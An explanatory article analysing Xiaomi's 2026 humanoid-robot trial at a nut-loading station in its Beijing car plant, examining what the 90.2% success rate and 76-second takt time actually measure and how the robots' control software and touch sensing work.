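# Xiaomi's March 2026 humanoid robot trial compared with human pace and reliability on a car assembly line

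## What did Xiaomi's robots do in the car factory?

On 2 March 2026 Xiaomi, a Chinese company that makes smartphones and, since 2024, electric cars, announced that humanoid robots had begun trial work at its car plant in Beijing. Two robots had spent three hours placing nuts at one workstation. They placed the nuts correctly on both sides of the workpiece in 90.2% of attempts and kept up with the plant's fastest production pace of one car every 76 seconds. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) reported the success rate and production pace the same day, using Xiaomi's own figures.

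A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person, with two arms, hands and usually two legs. It appeals to manufacturers because it might take over a workplace designed for people without the workplace having to be rebuilt. Whether it can do so depends largely on its speed and reliability, and Xiaomi gave a figure for each in March. By July, the success rate at the same station had risen to 98%, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). In November, Xiaomi reported a first eight-hour shift, at a different station, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026).

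### The plant and the station

The plant is in Yizhuang, an industrial district in south-east Beijing, and covers 718,000 square metres. It has six workshops: die casting, stamping, body-in-white (the bare metal body), painting, general assembly and batteries (Internet Info Agency, 2026). It builds the SU7 sedan and the YU7 SUV, as Weber (2026) notes in *Humanoid Robots Assemble Electric Vehicles in China*. The 76-second pace predates the robot trial, as it appears in Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *Foreign Diplomats Experience “Fast & Furious” at Xiaomi EV Hyperfactory* (2024), an account of an official visit in November 2024.

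The body shop alone already had more than 700 industrial robots at the time of that visit. Such machines are typically jointed arms, fixed in place, that repeat a programmed path. Xiaomi's July update compared the robots at the nut station with the pass rate of human workers, which implies that people do the same job. The whole plant therefore cannot have the 100% automation in assembly and inspection that Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, Lei Jun, claimed in a February 2026 livestream, as Internet Info Agency reported. Beijing Foreign Affairs Office claims only that all critical processes in the body shop run automatically, which leaves room for a good deal of manual work elsewhere.

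The robots worked in the die-casting workshop, at a station where nuts are fastened to the car's floor after it is cast. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line*, which draws on a statement Xiaomi posted on the social network Weibo, gives this location and calls the trial the company's first disclosed use of a humanoid in real car manufacturing. Die casting forces molten metal into a mould, and in "integrated" die casting one very large casting replaces many smaller parts that would otherwise be joined together. Some of the workshop's output already goes through automated checks. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots to be deployed across its factories* (2025) reports Lei's description of an X-ray machine with an AI vision model that inspects a large casting in two seconds, ten times faster than a manual check.

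The robots' nut station handled cast floors, well before they became part of finished cars. General assembly, where workers fit seats, trim and wheels, is a separate workshop. Many headlines put the robots on "the assembly line", which is true only if the term covers the whole plant. Robotics and Automation News found it unclear which model the floors were for.

### One cycle at the station

Xiaomi's robotics team described the work in a technical post, which survives in condensed English as Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*. Put together with the trade-press accounts, one cycle runs as follows:

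1. An automatic feeder presents a self-tapping nut, which is a nut that cuts its own thread as a machine drives it in.
2. The robot grasps the nut.
3. The robot carries the nut to a fixture and seats it over a positioning pin, a magnetic pin that fixes where the nut has to sit.
4. A slide table and the station's automatic tightening unit take over and fasten the nuts to the cast floor.

Xiaomi's video shows a robot on each side of the workpiece. Wilkins, in *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars*, writes that both worked on two legs, unlike some rival "humanoids" that sit on a fixed base. But they did not walk around. According to 辛 (2026), in the July Chinese report *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单*, the March robots only stood at their post by the nut station.

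The robots therefore did the second and third steps of the cycle. They handled nuts, not screws, and did no tightening, though several accounts differ. A news report reposted in World Trade Scanner's *Xiaomi Tests Self-Developed Humanoid Robots in Car Production at Barcelona Mobile Congress* (2026) describes the robots picking up "screw nuts" and tightening them on car floors. Wilkins describes them applying "lugnuts", which hold a wheel on. The Chinese term 辛 uses for the station, *shangjian*, is more exact than these descriptions because it means loading a part. Robotics and Automation News likewise reports that the robots place the nuts in a tightening fixture and the station then completes the fastening by itself.

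Xiaomi's robots placed the nuts, and ordinary machinery tightened them. Much of a threaded joint's quality depends on the tightening, when a tool has to apply the right torque (turning force) and stop at the right moment. The robots' work was close to what engineers call machine tending, which means supplying a machine with parts in the right position. This is a narrower job than "assembling cars", which limits what one can conclude from the trial. It is not trivial, though, because the ridges inside the nut and the pull of the magnet both disturb the placement, and a badly seated nut can spoil the tightening that follows.

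### Station, takt time and cycle time

The figure of 76 seconds is easy to misread without three terms from manufacturing. A *station* is a fixed place on a production line where workers or machines carry out one set piece of work on every unit that comes by. *Takt time* is the interval at which the line must finish one unit to meet its planned output:

takt time = available production time ÷ number of units required

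If a plant runs for eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, and needs to build 379 cars in that time, its takt time is 28,800 ÷ 379, or 76 seconds. That works out to 3,600 ÷ 76, or about 47 cars an hour. Every station on the line has the same takt time, whatever work it does.

*Cycle time* is the time from the start of one unit to the start of the next at a single station. If a station on a 76-second line could start a new unit every 70 seconds, it would wait six seconds each time and the rest of the line would be unaffected. If it needed 80 seconds and there were no stock of finished parts between stations, the whole line would drop to 45 cars an hour, because a line can't run faster than its slowest station.

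So 76 seconds is the pace the plant requires of the station, and Xiaomi's result is that the station kept that pace with robots loading the nuts. The figure does not measure how long the robots spent working in each cycle. Press accounts confuse the two, often by calling 76 seconds the "cycle time". The takt time would be 76 seconds even for the plant's quickest worker, so it does not show that the robots were rather slow, as Wilkins, for example, infers, though they may well have been. Xiaomi Tech also calls the 76-second cadence the "fastest", which suggests that the line sometimes runs more slowly and that Xiaomi held the robots to the most demanding setting.

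In an article published on the messaging service WeChat on 2 March, Lei called production takt the chasm between the laboratory and a real factory, as translated by Zhang and Xing (2026) in *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*. His explanation, however, is about reliability more than speed. He wrote that a laboratory can accept 10,000 failures for one success, while a factory needs 10,000 successes out of 10,000. Speed and reliability are separate requirements, although a robot that fumbles a nut and tries again uses up seconds that the line does not have. About one attempt in ten failed in the trial, far short of Lei's standard for reliability.

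### How Xiaomi presented the trial

Xiaomi's executives were fairly modest about the robots. Ma (2026) reported in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots start 'internship' at auto plant* that Lei acknowledged they might still look "clumsy" and called the trial a meaningful beginning. The company itself called the trial an "internship", and the term caught on. When the success rate reached 98% in July, 钟 (2026) joked in *雷军晒小米机器人工厂"实习"视频* that the robots were one percentage point short of a permanent contract.

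Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, made the same comparison in a CNBC interview at the Mobile World Congress, a trade show in Barcelona. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot ‘Interns’ Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) quotes him as saying that the robots "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns". Lu said that the biggest challenge was keeping up with the pace, and that the two robots managed it. According to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Trials Humanoid Robots at China EV Factory Assembly Line*, he also said that humanoids could eventually replace people in some kinds of work, or do work beyond human ability.

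The interview was less precise than Xiaomi's post about the success rate and the range of tasks. It described the robots as having completed about 90% of their assigned work, which could include partly finished jobs, whereas Xiaomi's technical figure counts only attempts that succeeded on both sides. TechRepublic reports that the robots installed nuts and moved materials during the three hours, but Xiaomi's 90.2% applies only to the nut station. Lei did mention that the robots had also begun to handle material boxes autonomously, and ChinaEVHome adds that they were being deployed and tested at a station for fitting the front emblem. The March announcement gave no success rate for either task.

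It is less clear how much human help the robots needed. Xiaomi described the three hours as continuous and autonomous, and the report reposted by World Trade Scanner used the stronger phrase "without human intervention". TechRepublic pointed out on 5 March that the company had not published how often operators had to step in. Autonomous operation normally means that no person steers the robot by remote control, but someone could still stand nearby to clear a jammed nut.

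With the announcement, Lei forecast that large numbers of humanoid robots would be working in Xiaomi's factories within five years. The forecast predated the trial, although some reports treated it as a result of it. TechNode reported at the start of December 2025 that Lei had given the same five-year horizon in an interview, where he also said he hoped to sell such robots to households later. The March results did not make the forecast more specific. Xiaomi gave no number of robots, unit cost or intermediate dates, according to World Trade Scanner. Lei did say that the mean time between failures, which is the average running time before something goes wrong, was steadily improving, but Monika gives no figure for it in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots go into operations on auto factory floors*.

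### Which robot it was

In its March statements, Xiaomi referred to "Xiaomi's humanoid robot" and named only the software, Xiaomi-Robotics-0. This is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Several outlets named the robot anyway. Weber and Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Join Xiaomi EV Line as ‘Interns’* both call the pair "CyberOne robots".

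CyberOne is the humanoid that Xiaomi presented in 2022. Both outlets cite Lu's interview with CNBC, but his quoted remarks mention only "the two humanoid robots". Humanoid.guide's summary of the interview mentions CyberOne as background, describing it as an earlier product that Xiaomi does not sell. The two outlets probably mistook this background for a description of the robots in the trial. Robotics and Automation News was more careful and wrote that Xiaomi "appears to be using related technologies".

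Later reports do not quite settle which robot did the March trial. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* says the July update also did not name the model. Xiaomi first showed a new-generation humanoid in public on 19 August 2026, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026) reports that this robot had by then trained in the car plant for roughly four months, on tasks including nut installation. On a strict count, that training began in April, so an earlier machine must have done the three-hour trial in March. But Xiaomi had also described the span from March to July as "four months", and the August figure may repeat that.

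The robot is most safely described as an unnamed humanoid that Xiaomi developed itself, possibly an early version of the August model. 钟 reports that Xiaomi began its robot project in 2021 and started validation on the production line in Yizhuang in 2025, so the three hours that Xiaomi made public in March came after earlier work in the same plant.

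## What does the 90.2% figure measure?

The 90.2% is a dual-side success rate, meaning that an attempt succeeds only if both robots seat their nuts. An attempt counts as one failure whether one robot fails or both do.

The accounts closest to Xiaomi agree that the figure covers installation on both sides of the workstation. Humanoid.guide, working from the company's Weibo statement, gives the rate for "simultaneous installation on both sides of the workstation". Internet Info Agency (2026), citing Lei, calls it "bilateral installation". Xiaomi seems to have kept the same measure afterwards, since 钟 describes the July rise to 98% as a rise in the dual-side rate. "Simultaneous" probably means only that both sides had to be right in the same cycle, not that the robots had to release their nuts at the same instant.

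This is a sensible way to score the station. If either robot misses a nut, the car floor is unfinished, however well the other robot did its part.

### Looser versions in the press

Wilkins writes that the robots completed "90.2 percent of the work", and Outlook Business gives the figure as "over 90% of assigned tasks". Both cite Lu's CNBC interview. These phrases describe a different quantity from Xiaomi's wording, though they sound equivalent.

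Fitting one nut on each side of 100 car floors takes 200 nuts. By Xiaomi's measure, about 10 of the 100 floors fail. If the robots had instead placed 90.2% of the individual nuts correctly, they would have misplaced about 20. Scattered at random, those 20 nuts would cause 18 or 19 floors to fail. Read literally, the press version therefore implies about twice as many mistakes as Xiaomi reported.

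According to Humanoid.guide's account of the interview, the two robots completed "90% of assigned work within three hours", which could instead mean that they had finished nine-tenths of a quota when time ran out. In that case they were too slow, which would contradict Lu's statement in the same interview that they kept up with the line.

### How many attempts lie behind it?

Xiaomi did not publish the number of attempts. It can only be inferred from the length of the trial and the pace of the line. Three hours is 10,800 seconds, so:

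10,800 ÷ 76 ≈ 142 cycles

142 × 9.8% ≈ 14 failures

Over 180 minutes, 14 failures is an average of one about every 13 minutes.

The estimate assumes that the robots made one attempt per cycle and that the station ran at 76 seconds throughout. The second assumption is weaker because China Daily's *Xiaomi Factory Rolls Out a New Car Every 76 Seconds* (2025) gives 76 seconds as the plant's average pace, whereas Xiaomi calls it the fastest. If Xiaomi is right, some cycles in the trial may have been longer, so 142 attempts is more likely to be too high than too low. At 90 seconds a cycle, for example, the robots would have made 120 attempts and failed about 12 times.

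Only certain pairs of whole numbers give a success rate that rounds to 90.2%, which allows a small check on the sample size. Fourteen failures in 142 attempts gives 90.1%, but 14 in 143 gives 90.2%, and a 143rd attempt could have begun just before the three hours were up. Thirteen failures in 133 attempts or 12 in 122 would also fit. The published rate is therefore compatible with a sample of roughly this size, but the check can't identify the true count.

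A sample of 142 is small for a percentage quoted to one decimal place. One failure more or fewer would have changed the result by 0.7 percentage points. If the robots had repeated the trial under identical conditions, the number of failures would probably have differed from 14 by chance.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true underlying rate in about 95 of every 100 such trials. For 128 successes in 142 attempts, the Wilson method, a standard one for percentages, gives a range of roughly 84% to 94%. The trial is therefore compatible with a long-run failure rate anywhere from about one attempt in seventeen to one in six. July's 98% lies above this range, which suggests a real improvement, although Humanoid.guide notes that Xiaomi did not give the number of parts handled in July either.

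The interval allows only for chance, and it assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely. On a real station, failures may well come in clusters, such as when a fixture shifts slightly and several placements in a row go wrong. The 142 attempts would then contain less information than the calculation assumes, and the true range would be wider.

The interval also cannot correct for Xiaomi choosing which run to announce. The company had been validating robots at the plant since 2025, so it presumably had other runs to choose from. If this three-hour run was the best of several, the robots' usual rate in March was below 90.2%.

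### What the figure implies for each robot

A robot can do better individually than the pair does together, because either one can spoil an attempt. Suppose that the two are equally good and fail independently, so that a mistake on one side has no bearing on the other. If each succeeds with probability *p*, both succeed with probability *p* × *p*. Setting this equal to 0.902 gives:

*p* = √0.902 ≈ 0.95

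Each robot would then fail about one attempt in 20, or about seven times in 142 cycles. The two would hardly ever fail in the same cycle.

The success rate for a single nut depends on how many nuts each robot placed per cycle. Xiaomi did not give that number, and none of the press accounts supplies it. Under the same assumption of independence, the possibilities look like this:

| Nuts on each side | Nuts per attempt | Success rate per nut | Misplaced nuts |
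|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95.0% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 97.5% | 1 in 39 |
| 3 | 6 | 98.3% | 1 in 59 |

The same headline figure can therefore describe quite different levels of skill, so a comparison with another robot or a person has to use the same unit. If each of Xiaomi's robots placed one nut per cycle in March, a competitor that reported 95% for single placements would be no better than they were.

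Assuming that the two robots fail independently is convenient, but it likely overstates each one's success rate. Both work on the same casting, so a casting that sits slightly out of position could make both fail at once. The more often their failures coincide, the lower each robot's own success rate must be, down to 90.2% if they always fail together. If they never failed in the same cycle, the average for the two sides would be 95.1%, barely above the independent case.

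The two robots also don't have to be equally good, since one could have made all 14 mistakes. Xiaomi may well know how many each made. ChinaEVHome describes a still from the company's video as showing performance metrics on screen for each robot, but doesn't give the values.

### What Xiaomi did not publish

Several journalists noted that Xiaomi gave little detail about the number. eWeek's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* lists the count of completed cycles and the robots' uptime among the missing facts. Christa's *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* reported in July that it was still unclear what counted as an error and whether Xiaomi had accounted for rework, and that there was no independent review of the metric.

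Xiaomi's research publications do not supply the missing information. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the paper on the robots' control model, dates from the month before the announcement. Xiaomi's own robot data in the paper came from people remotely controlling robots in two tasks, taking apart Lego and folding towels.

Xiaomi's most important omission is a count of interventions, the moments when a person has to correct, restart or replace the robot's work. If staff stepped in only after an attempt had failed, the 90.2% is still correct, though the robots may have needed help about every 13 minutes. If someone freed a jammed nut mid-cycle and Xiaomi still recorded a success, the rate is too high. Five such cases would lower the robots' unaided result to 123 out of 142, or 87%.

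More information is available about Xiaomi's later eight-hour run. According to 钟, the robots in that run pulled out stuck parts and reinserted them without help, and the safety staff standing by never had to step in. For the March trial, the only indication that the robots worked without help is Xiaomi's use of the word "autonomous".

Placements that a robot corrected by itself probably counted as successes. ChinaEVHome's descriptions of pictures of successful installations include "primary and secondary adjustments" as well as direct placement. If so, 90.2% is the share of attempts that eventually succeeded, and the share in which both nuts went on without correction was lower. This is a defensible way to count, since a quick adjustment doesn't delay the line if it fits within the cycle. Xiaomi also designs its robots to correct themselves. 辛 describes how, at another station in July, a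 robot that failed to insert a part would sense the resistance, adjust its posture and try again.

It is harder to guess how Xiaomi counted it when a robot dropped a nut and fetched another. Xiaomi could have recorded one success, or a failure followed by a success. Recording both would produce more attempts than cycles, and the estimate of 142 would no longer hold.

Corrections take time, so some successful attempts may have run past the 76-second limit. Xiaomi published the success rate and the time limit together but did not state that every successful attempt finished within the limit. The robots might have met the pace only on average. A working station needs nuts placed both correctly and on time, and the share of attempts that met both conditions could be below 90.2%.

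The success rate also doesn't measure stoppages, because it covers only the attempts the robots made. If a robot had frozen for five minutes, the station would have missed about four floors, but the rate might not have changed. In TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026), Lei lists mean time between failures and single-task success rate as separate indicators. Xiaomi describes the three hours as continuous, so a long stoppage is unlikely, but shorter pauses are possible.

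Xiaomi did not disclose whether the robots' own perception system, the station's sensors or human inspectors scored each attempt. Xiaomi Tech describes a perception system that combines vision, touch and the position of the robot's joints to work out the state of the task. The system also supplied the reward signal for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. If it also scored the trial, a slightly loose nut that seemed properly seated could have been counted as a success.

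"Installation" is ambiguous too, since it might mean placing a nut on its pin or fastening it to the floor. The failures Xiaomi Tech lists are jams, loose fits on the pin and missed placements. All of these concern placing the nut, so the rate probably excludes failures during tightening.

Xiaomi did not say whether the castings went into cars for sale, and the March accounts do not mention customers' cars. If this was normal production, the robots had to handle whatever variation the castings had, and someone had to find and correct each of the 14 or so failures before the floors moved on. If Xiaomi used test castings, or sent the same few through the station repeatedly, the conditions were easier. The 76 seconds would then have been the team's own target, with no cars waiting behind the robots.

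## How do the robots place a nut, and why do they sometimes fail?

The hard part is lowering the nut the last few millimetres onto the positioning pin. Each nut has an internal spline, a set of ridges around the inside of its hole, and it drops fully onto the pin only if the ridges line up. The robot has to hold the nut centred and level above the pin and turn it to an angle that fits.

### What goes wrong at the pin

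The nut sits differently in the hand after each grasp. ChinaEVHome attributes this to the spline, but ridges inside a nut should hardly affect fingers that hold it from outside. The grip probably varies for other reasons, such as how the nut lay in the feeder. The variation probably matters because the spline has to line up with the pin, whereas a plain nut would fit over a smooth round pin at any angle.

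A spline with *n* evenly spaced ridges repeats every 360/*n* degrees, so a nut held at a random angle is at most 180/*n* degrees from one that fits. Xiaomi did not publish the number of ridges. If there were 12, the nut would be off by at most 15 degrees, and by 7.5 degrees on average. The robot would only need to turn the nut slightly, but it must choose the right direction, and its cameras can't see the nut's ridges as the nut comes down over the pin.

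The magnet in the pin presumably holds the nut in place until the tightening unit starts work, but it also pulls on the nut while the robot is still holding it. A magnet's pull on steel grows steeply as the gap closes, so the disturbance is greatest when the hand has to make its finest corrections. The pull helps if the nut is centred and level, but if the nut is tilted, the magnet pulls hardest on the nearer edge and can tilt it further.

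Xiaomi Tech says that the nut jams and stays only partly installed when the ridges don't line up with the pin, and that the varying grip and the magnet can also leave it loose on the pin or make the robot miss the pin altogether. Xiaomi did not say how many of the March failures were of each kind. A camera can spot a missing nut, but one that is loose or has jammed a millimetre too high looks much like a good one.

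The robots could also correct a placement that started badly. Based on Xiaomi's pictures, ChinaEVHome describes successful installations in which the robot worked the nut into place using rotations, sideways adjustments and angled approaches.

### From camera images to arm movements

The robots' arm movements start with Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the VLA model. It has 4.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in two connected networks. The larger network, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, processes the camera images and a written instruction. The smaller one, a diffusion transformer, uses the result and the robot's joint positions to generate movements.

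It does so by a technique called flow matching. During training, Xiaomi's researchers mixed a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ε* in varying proportions:

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and as *τ* approaches 1 it becomes the recorded movement. The network learned to predict the direction from the noise towards the movement. On the robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes five steps, each in the direction it predicts.

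The method suits tasks with more than one good solution. Suppose a nut is halfway between two angles that fit. Turning it either way would work, but a network that had learned the average of the two movements would not turn it at all. Starting from random noise lets the network settle on one of the two movements.

Each time it runs, the model plans the next second of movement in 30 small steps. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, this takes 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Xiaomi's robot would move in jerks if it waited for each plan, so it continues with the old one while the model computes the new one. The new plan accounts for movements already under way, but it can't account for anything unexpected that happens while the model is computing it, such as a nut slipping towards the magnet.

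This continuous movement seems to reduce precision somewhat. In one of the paper's two real-world tests, a robot with two six-joint arms took apart Lego structures and sorted the bricks. Versions of the software that paused to compute had slightly higher success rates than versions that kept moving. According to Xiaomi's researchers, the continuous versions reacted less to what was happening, so they grasped less precisely and sometimes made bricks shoot out of the gripper. Xiaomi's own continuous version still sorted the most bricks per minute. A nut station with a fixed takt time requires both speed and precision, so the same trade-off probably applies there.

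In the other test, folding towels, a robot using an earlier method of continuous movement often got stuck after picking up several layers of towel at once. It flung the towel repeatedly without flattening it, because the model had learned to copy its own previous movements instead of responding to the cameras. Xiaomi changed the training so that later parts of each plan could not draw on those movements, and its version avoided the loop. A robot could get stuck in the same way on a jammed nut, repeating a push that won't free it.

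Neither test involved nuts. In April 2026, Xiaomi added the closest published task to its web page for the model, also titled *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. After training on 20 hours of data, a robot put three pairs of earbuds into their charging cases without a failure. Like the nuts, earbuds are small and have to go in the right way round. But six insertions are too few to establish reliability, because a robot that failed one time in ten would still complete six in a row about half the time.

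### Learning from failed attempts

A VLA model learns mostly by imitating recordings of people steering robots by remote control. These recordings are slow to make, and they show few recoveries from jams unless the operators cause jams on purpose. Xiaomi therefore added reinforcement learning so that the robots could also learn from their own attempts.

ChinaEVHome describes a diagram of the training process that includes an "actor", the diffusion transformer that generates movements, and a "critic", a second network that estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success. Training starts with recorded data and continues with live attempts. Xiaomi did not publish how many attempts the nut station took or how long this training lasted.

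Xiaomi Tech's post links to an earlier study by the company that does give such figures. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single seven-joint arm to stand a bolt upright, pick it up and fit it into a slot partly out of view. They started with 20 demonstrations of each subtask. The arm then practised each subtask about 100 times, receiving a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

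A person supervised the practice and used a hand controller to correct the arm when it went wrong. If a correction added up to more than a millimetre in some direction over half a second, the software also recorded it as a verbal command, such as "move right and forward". The main network learned from the corrected movement, and a second network learned which adjustment went with each command. The second network influenced the arm indirectly, by shifting the random noise from which the main network generated its movements. This left the main network's general skills intact.

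After 20 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded in 60% of trials on average. After 101 minutes, it succeeded in all 25 trials of each subtask. Without the second network, it succeeded in only 86.7% of trials after 128 minutes.

Jin and colleagues then had the arm handle several bolts in a row, with three steps for each bolt. One failed step spoiled the whole run. With four bolts, or 12 steps, the arm completed 5 runs out of 10. If every step has the same chance of success *p*, and the steps are independent, then:

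*p*¹² = 0.5

*p* = 0.5^(1/12) ≈ 0.944

So a robot that gets about 94% of its steps right will finish a 12-step job only half the time. The shorter runs give similar values:

| Bolts in a row | Steps | Completed runs | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 of 10 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 6 of 10 | 91.8% |
| 3 | 9 | 6 of 10 | 94.5% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 of 10 | 94.4% |

These values are hard to reconcile with the 100% success rate in the separate tests. If each step succeeded 94.4% of the time, 75 successes in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the steps were probably also harder in sequence. Jin and colleagues mainly blame errors that built up during assembly, where the arm had a poor view of the slot. For example, a bolt that is slightly crooked after the first step makes the next two harder.

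This is less of a problem at the nut station, because every cycle starts with a new nut from the feeder. If each robot placed one nut, an attempt also took only four steps, two grasps and two placements. A success rate of 90.2% over four steps implies 0.902^(1/4), or about 97.5%, for each step. By this rough estimate, the factory robots were more reliable per step than the bolt arm, though the steps were different.

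The 100% figure does not show that the arm could do the job alone, because an operator could correct it during testing with spoken-style commands such as "move to the right". Jin and colleagues list this dependence on human supervision as a limitation.

In the bolt study, the researchers also tried the trained software on a second arm, where its success rate fell from 100% to zero. They attributed this mainly to differences in how the arms were installed and in the camera background. When they trained on both arms together, the software reached nearly 100% after 47 minutes. Xiaomi's nut station also used two robots, each with its own view of the workpiece, so skill on one side might not have transferred to the other. However, the bolt study used much smaller VLA models, with 0.27 and 0.6 billion parameters, and a larger model with broader training may transfer better.

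### What the robots can feel

The bolt arm used only camera images and a signal showing whether its gripper was open or closed. The factory robots combined vision with touch and joint positions. Xiaomi says this is because vision is unreliable when the light changes or the view is blocked, and touch can mislead when the hand bumps into nearby equipment (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Joint positions help in doubtful cases. For instance, if a nut looks seated but the hand has stopped slightly too high, the nut has probably jammed.

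The published version of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has no input for touch, so Xiaomi must have added one or processed touch separately. *TacRefineNet* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate network Xiaomi had already developed, which corrects a poor grasp by touch alone. The network uses a five-fingered hand with a grid of 99 pressure sensors, about 1.1 mm apart, in each fingertip.

A person first places the object in the hand in the desired position, and the system stores the resulting pressure pattern as its target. The hand then works in a loop. It grasps the object, and the network compares the pressure at the fingertips with the target and calculates how far the wrist should shift and turn. The hand opens, the wrist moves, and the hand grasps again. The hand has to regrasp because motors drive only six of its 11 joints, which leaves the fingers too little freedom to roll an object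 into position. Each repetition would take time out of the 76-second cycle.

In the first tests, the network, which had trained on simulated grasps and a small amount of real data, succeeded in all five attempts at each of three combinations of starting and target position. Success meant ending within 5 mm and about 3 degrees of the target, which took two to five corrections on average.

Wang and colleagues then tried 16 pairs of starting and target positions, five times each. After ten corrections, the hand was on average millimetres from the target (2 mm in the best case) and less than 6 degrees off. With a flat object it had not trained on, the network could correct the object's roll, but the straight shape produced ambiguous pressure patterns that limited corrections in other directions. Wang and colleagues say the main limitation is that the method so far works on only a single object.

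The tests used flat objects, not the factory nuts, and a grasp that counted as a success could still have been too inaccurate for the station. An ordinary M8 nut has a hole less than 8 mm wide, so a nut held 5 mm out of place would not fit onto the pin. In the first three tests, ten corrections left errors of between 1 and 3 mm, which is closer to the accuracy needed to fit a nut onto the pin.

The test results do not predict how often the robots would fail at the nut station. There, they handled the same part every time, which suits a method that works on a single object, and they had cameras to help.

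The sensors are also limited to measuring pressure at right angles to the fingertip. A sideways tug from the magnet, or the resistance of a spline as the nut turns, would show up only indirectly, as a change in how the pressure is spread. Xiaomi did not say whether the robot hands in the factory used the same sensors.

### Keeping the robot steady

Unlike a factory arm bolted to the floor, a two-legged robot shifts its weight when it reaches for the pin, and the rest of its body has to compensate to keep the hand on target. Xiaomi uses a whole-body controller for this, separate from the VLA model.

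One part of the controller relies on quadratic programming, a mathematical method that finds the joint commands with the smallest total squared error while respecting limits such as a joint's range. Xiaomi Tech lists its four priorities, in order, as balance, safety, the task and other metrics. The order is strict, so a lower priority may use only the freedom that the higher ones leave over. Xiaomi achieves this with null-space projection. For two priorities, the textbook form is:

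*q̇* = *J*₁⁺*v*₁ + (*I* − *J*₁⁺*J*₁)*q̇*₂

Here *q̇* is the set of joint speeds the controller sends, and *v*₁ is the motion the first priority requires. The matrix *J*₁ describes how joint speeds produce that motion, *J*₁⁺ is its pseudo-inverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one), and *I* is the identity matrix. The joint speeds that would best serve the second priority are *q̇*₂, and the bracket removes any part of them that would disturb the first priority.

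The robot can bend its hips or move its free arm to stay upright while the hand stays over the pin. If it can't do both, it keeps its balance and lets the hand move, because placing the nut is only its third priority. A wobble could therefore spoil a placement even when the model and the sensors worked correctly. Xiaomi does not list balance among the causes of failure, and a robot that stands still at its post should seldom have to move its hand to stay upright.

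The controller solves the whole problem in less than a millisecond, so it could correct the robot's posture about 80 times while the VLA model computes a single plan. This means the robot can regain its balance without waiting for the model.

The other part of the controller learned to keep the robot balanced through reinforcement learning in simulation, and Xiaomi then used it on the real robot without further training. Robotics and Automation News reports that it trained on millions of random disturbances, Xiaomi Tech reports billions, and Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly* gives hundreds of millions. The last figure is probably right, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of 100 million, which translators often get wrong.

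### Which parts ran in the factory?

Zhang and Xing report that Lei attributed the robots' work at the nut station to Xiaomi-Robotics-0, perception through several senses, and reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's technical post also lists the whole-body controller. The evidence that these four were part of the March trial comes from the company itself.

It is less certain how much of TacRefineNet the robots used. ChinaEVHome credits it with supporting the result, and Xiaomi Tech presents it as the robots' sense of touch, but neither describes the robots opening their hands and regrasping nuts until the pressure matched a stored pattern, as the full method requires. Xiaomi may have used the full method, or only the sensors and some of the software. The "secondary adjustments" in Xiaomi's pictures would fit either.

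The only connection between the bolt study and the trial is a link in Xiaomi's post. Both the study and the factory training started with recorded data and continued with live attempts, but Xiaomi did not say that the nut robots had a second network or learned from verbal corrections. The bolt study used a single arm, TacRefineNet used a two-armed robot on wheels, and the VLA paper used a pair of arms. None of them tested a robot on legs, so the trial is the only public evidence that all the parts work together.

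It does not show how much each part contributed. Xiaomi Tech writes that touch made the work significantly more stable, but gives no success rate for the robots without it. Testing the robots with and without touch, a comparison engineers call an ablation, would show whether most failures came from poor perception, imprecise movement or something else. Xiaomi's list of what still had to improve before wider use includes whole-body coordination and the efficiency of the hands, as well as pace and pass rate, so the company evidently did not see the AI model as the only obstacle.

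Xiaomi also did not explain which changes raised the success rate to 98% by July. That month it published a successor to the VLA model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training the new model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement data. The first model was trained on about 200 million time steps of robot data, or some 1,900 hours at 30 steps a second. The new model may have had no part in the July result, since Xiaomi did not say which version the nut robots were using by then.

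## Does a 76-second cycle match the pace of human workers?

Xiaomi says the robots kept up with the line, but that does not mean they worked as fast as people. A worker who needs 10 seconds for a job and a robot that needs 70 can both keep up with a 76-second cycle, and the line builds the same number of cars either way. Xiaomi published no time for a person at the nut station, so comparing their speeds requires an estimate.

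Xiaomi's human benchmark is for quality. In July, TechNode reported that the robots' 98% was one percentage point short of the human rate, which puts the workers at about 99%. Humanoid.guide points out that Xiaomi gave no cycle time with the 98% figure, and 钟, looking back in November, mentions the 76 seconds only for March. The robots may have reached 98% at the 76-second pace, or Xiaomi may have allowed them longer.

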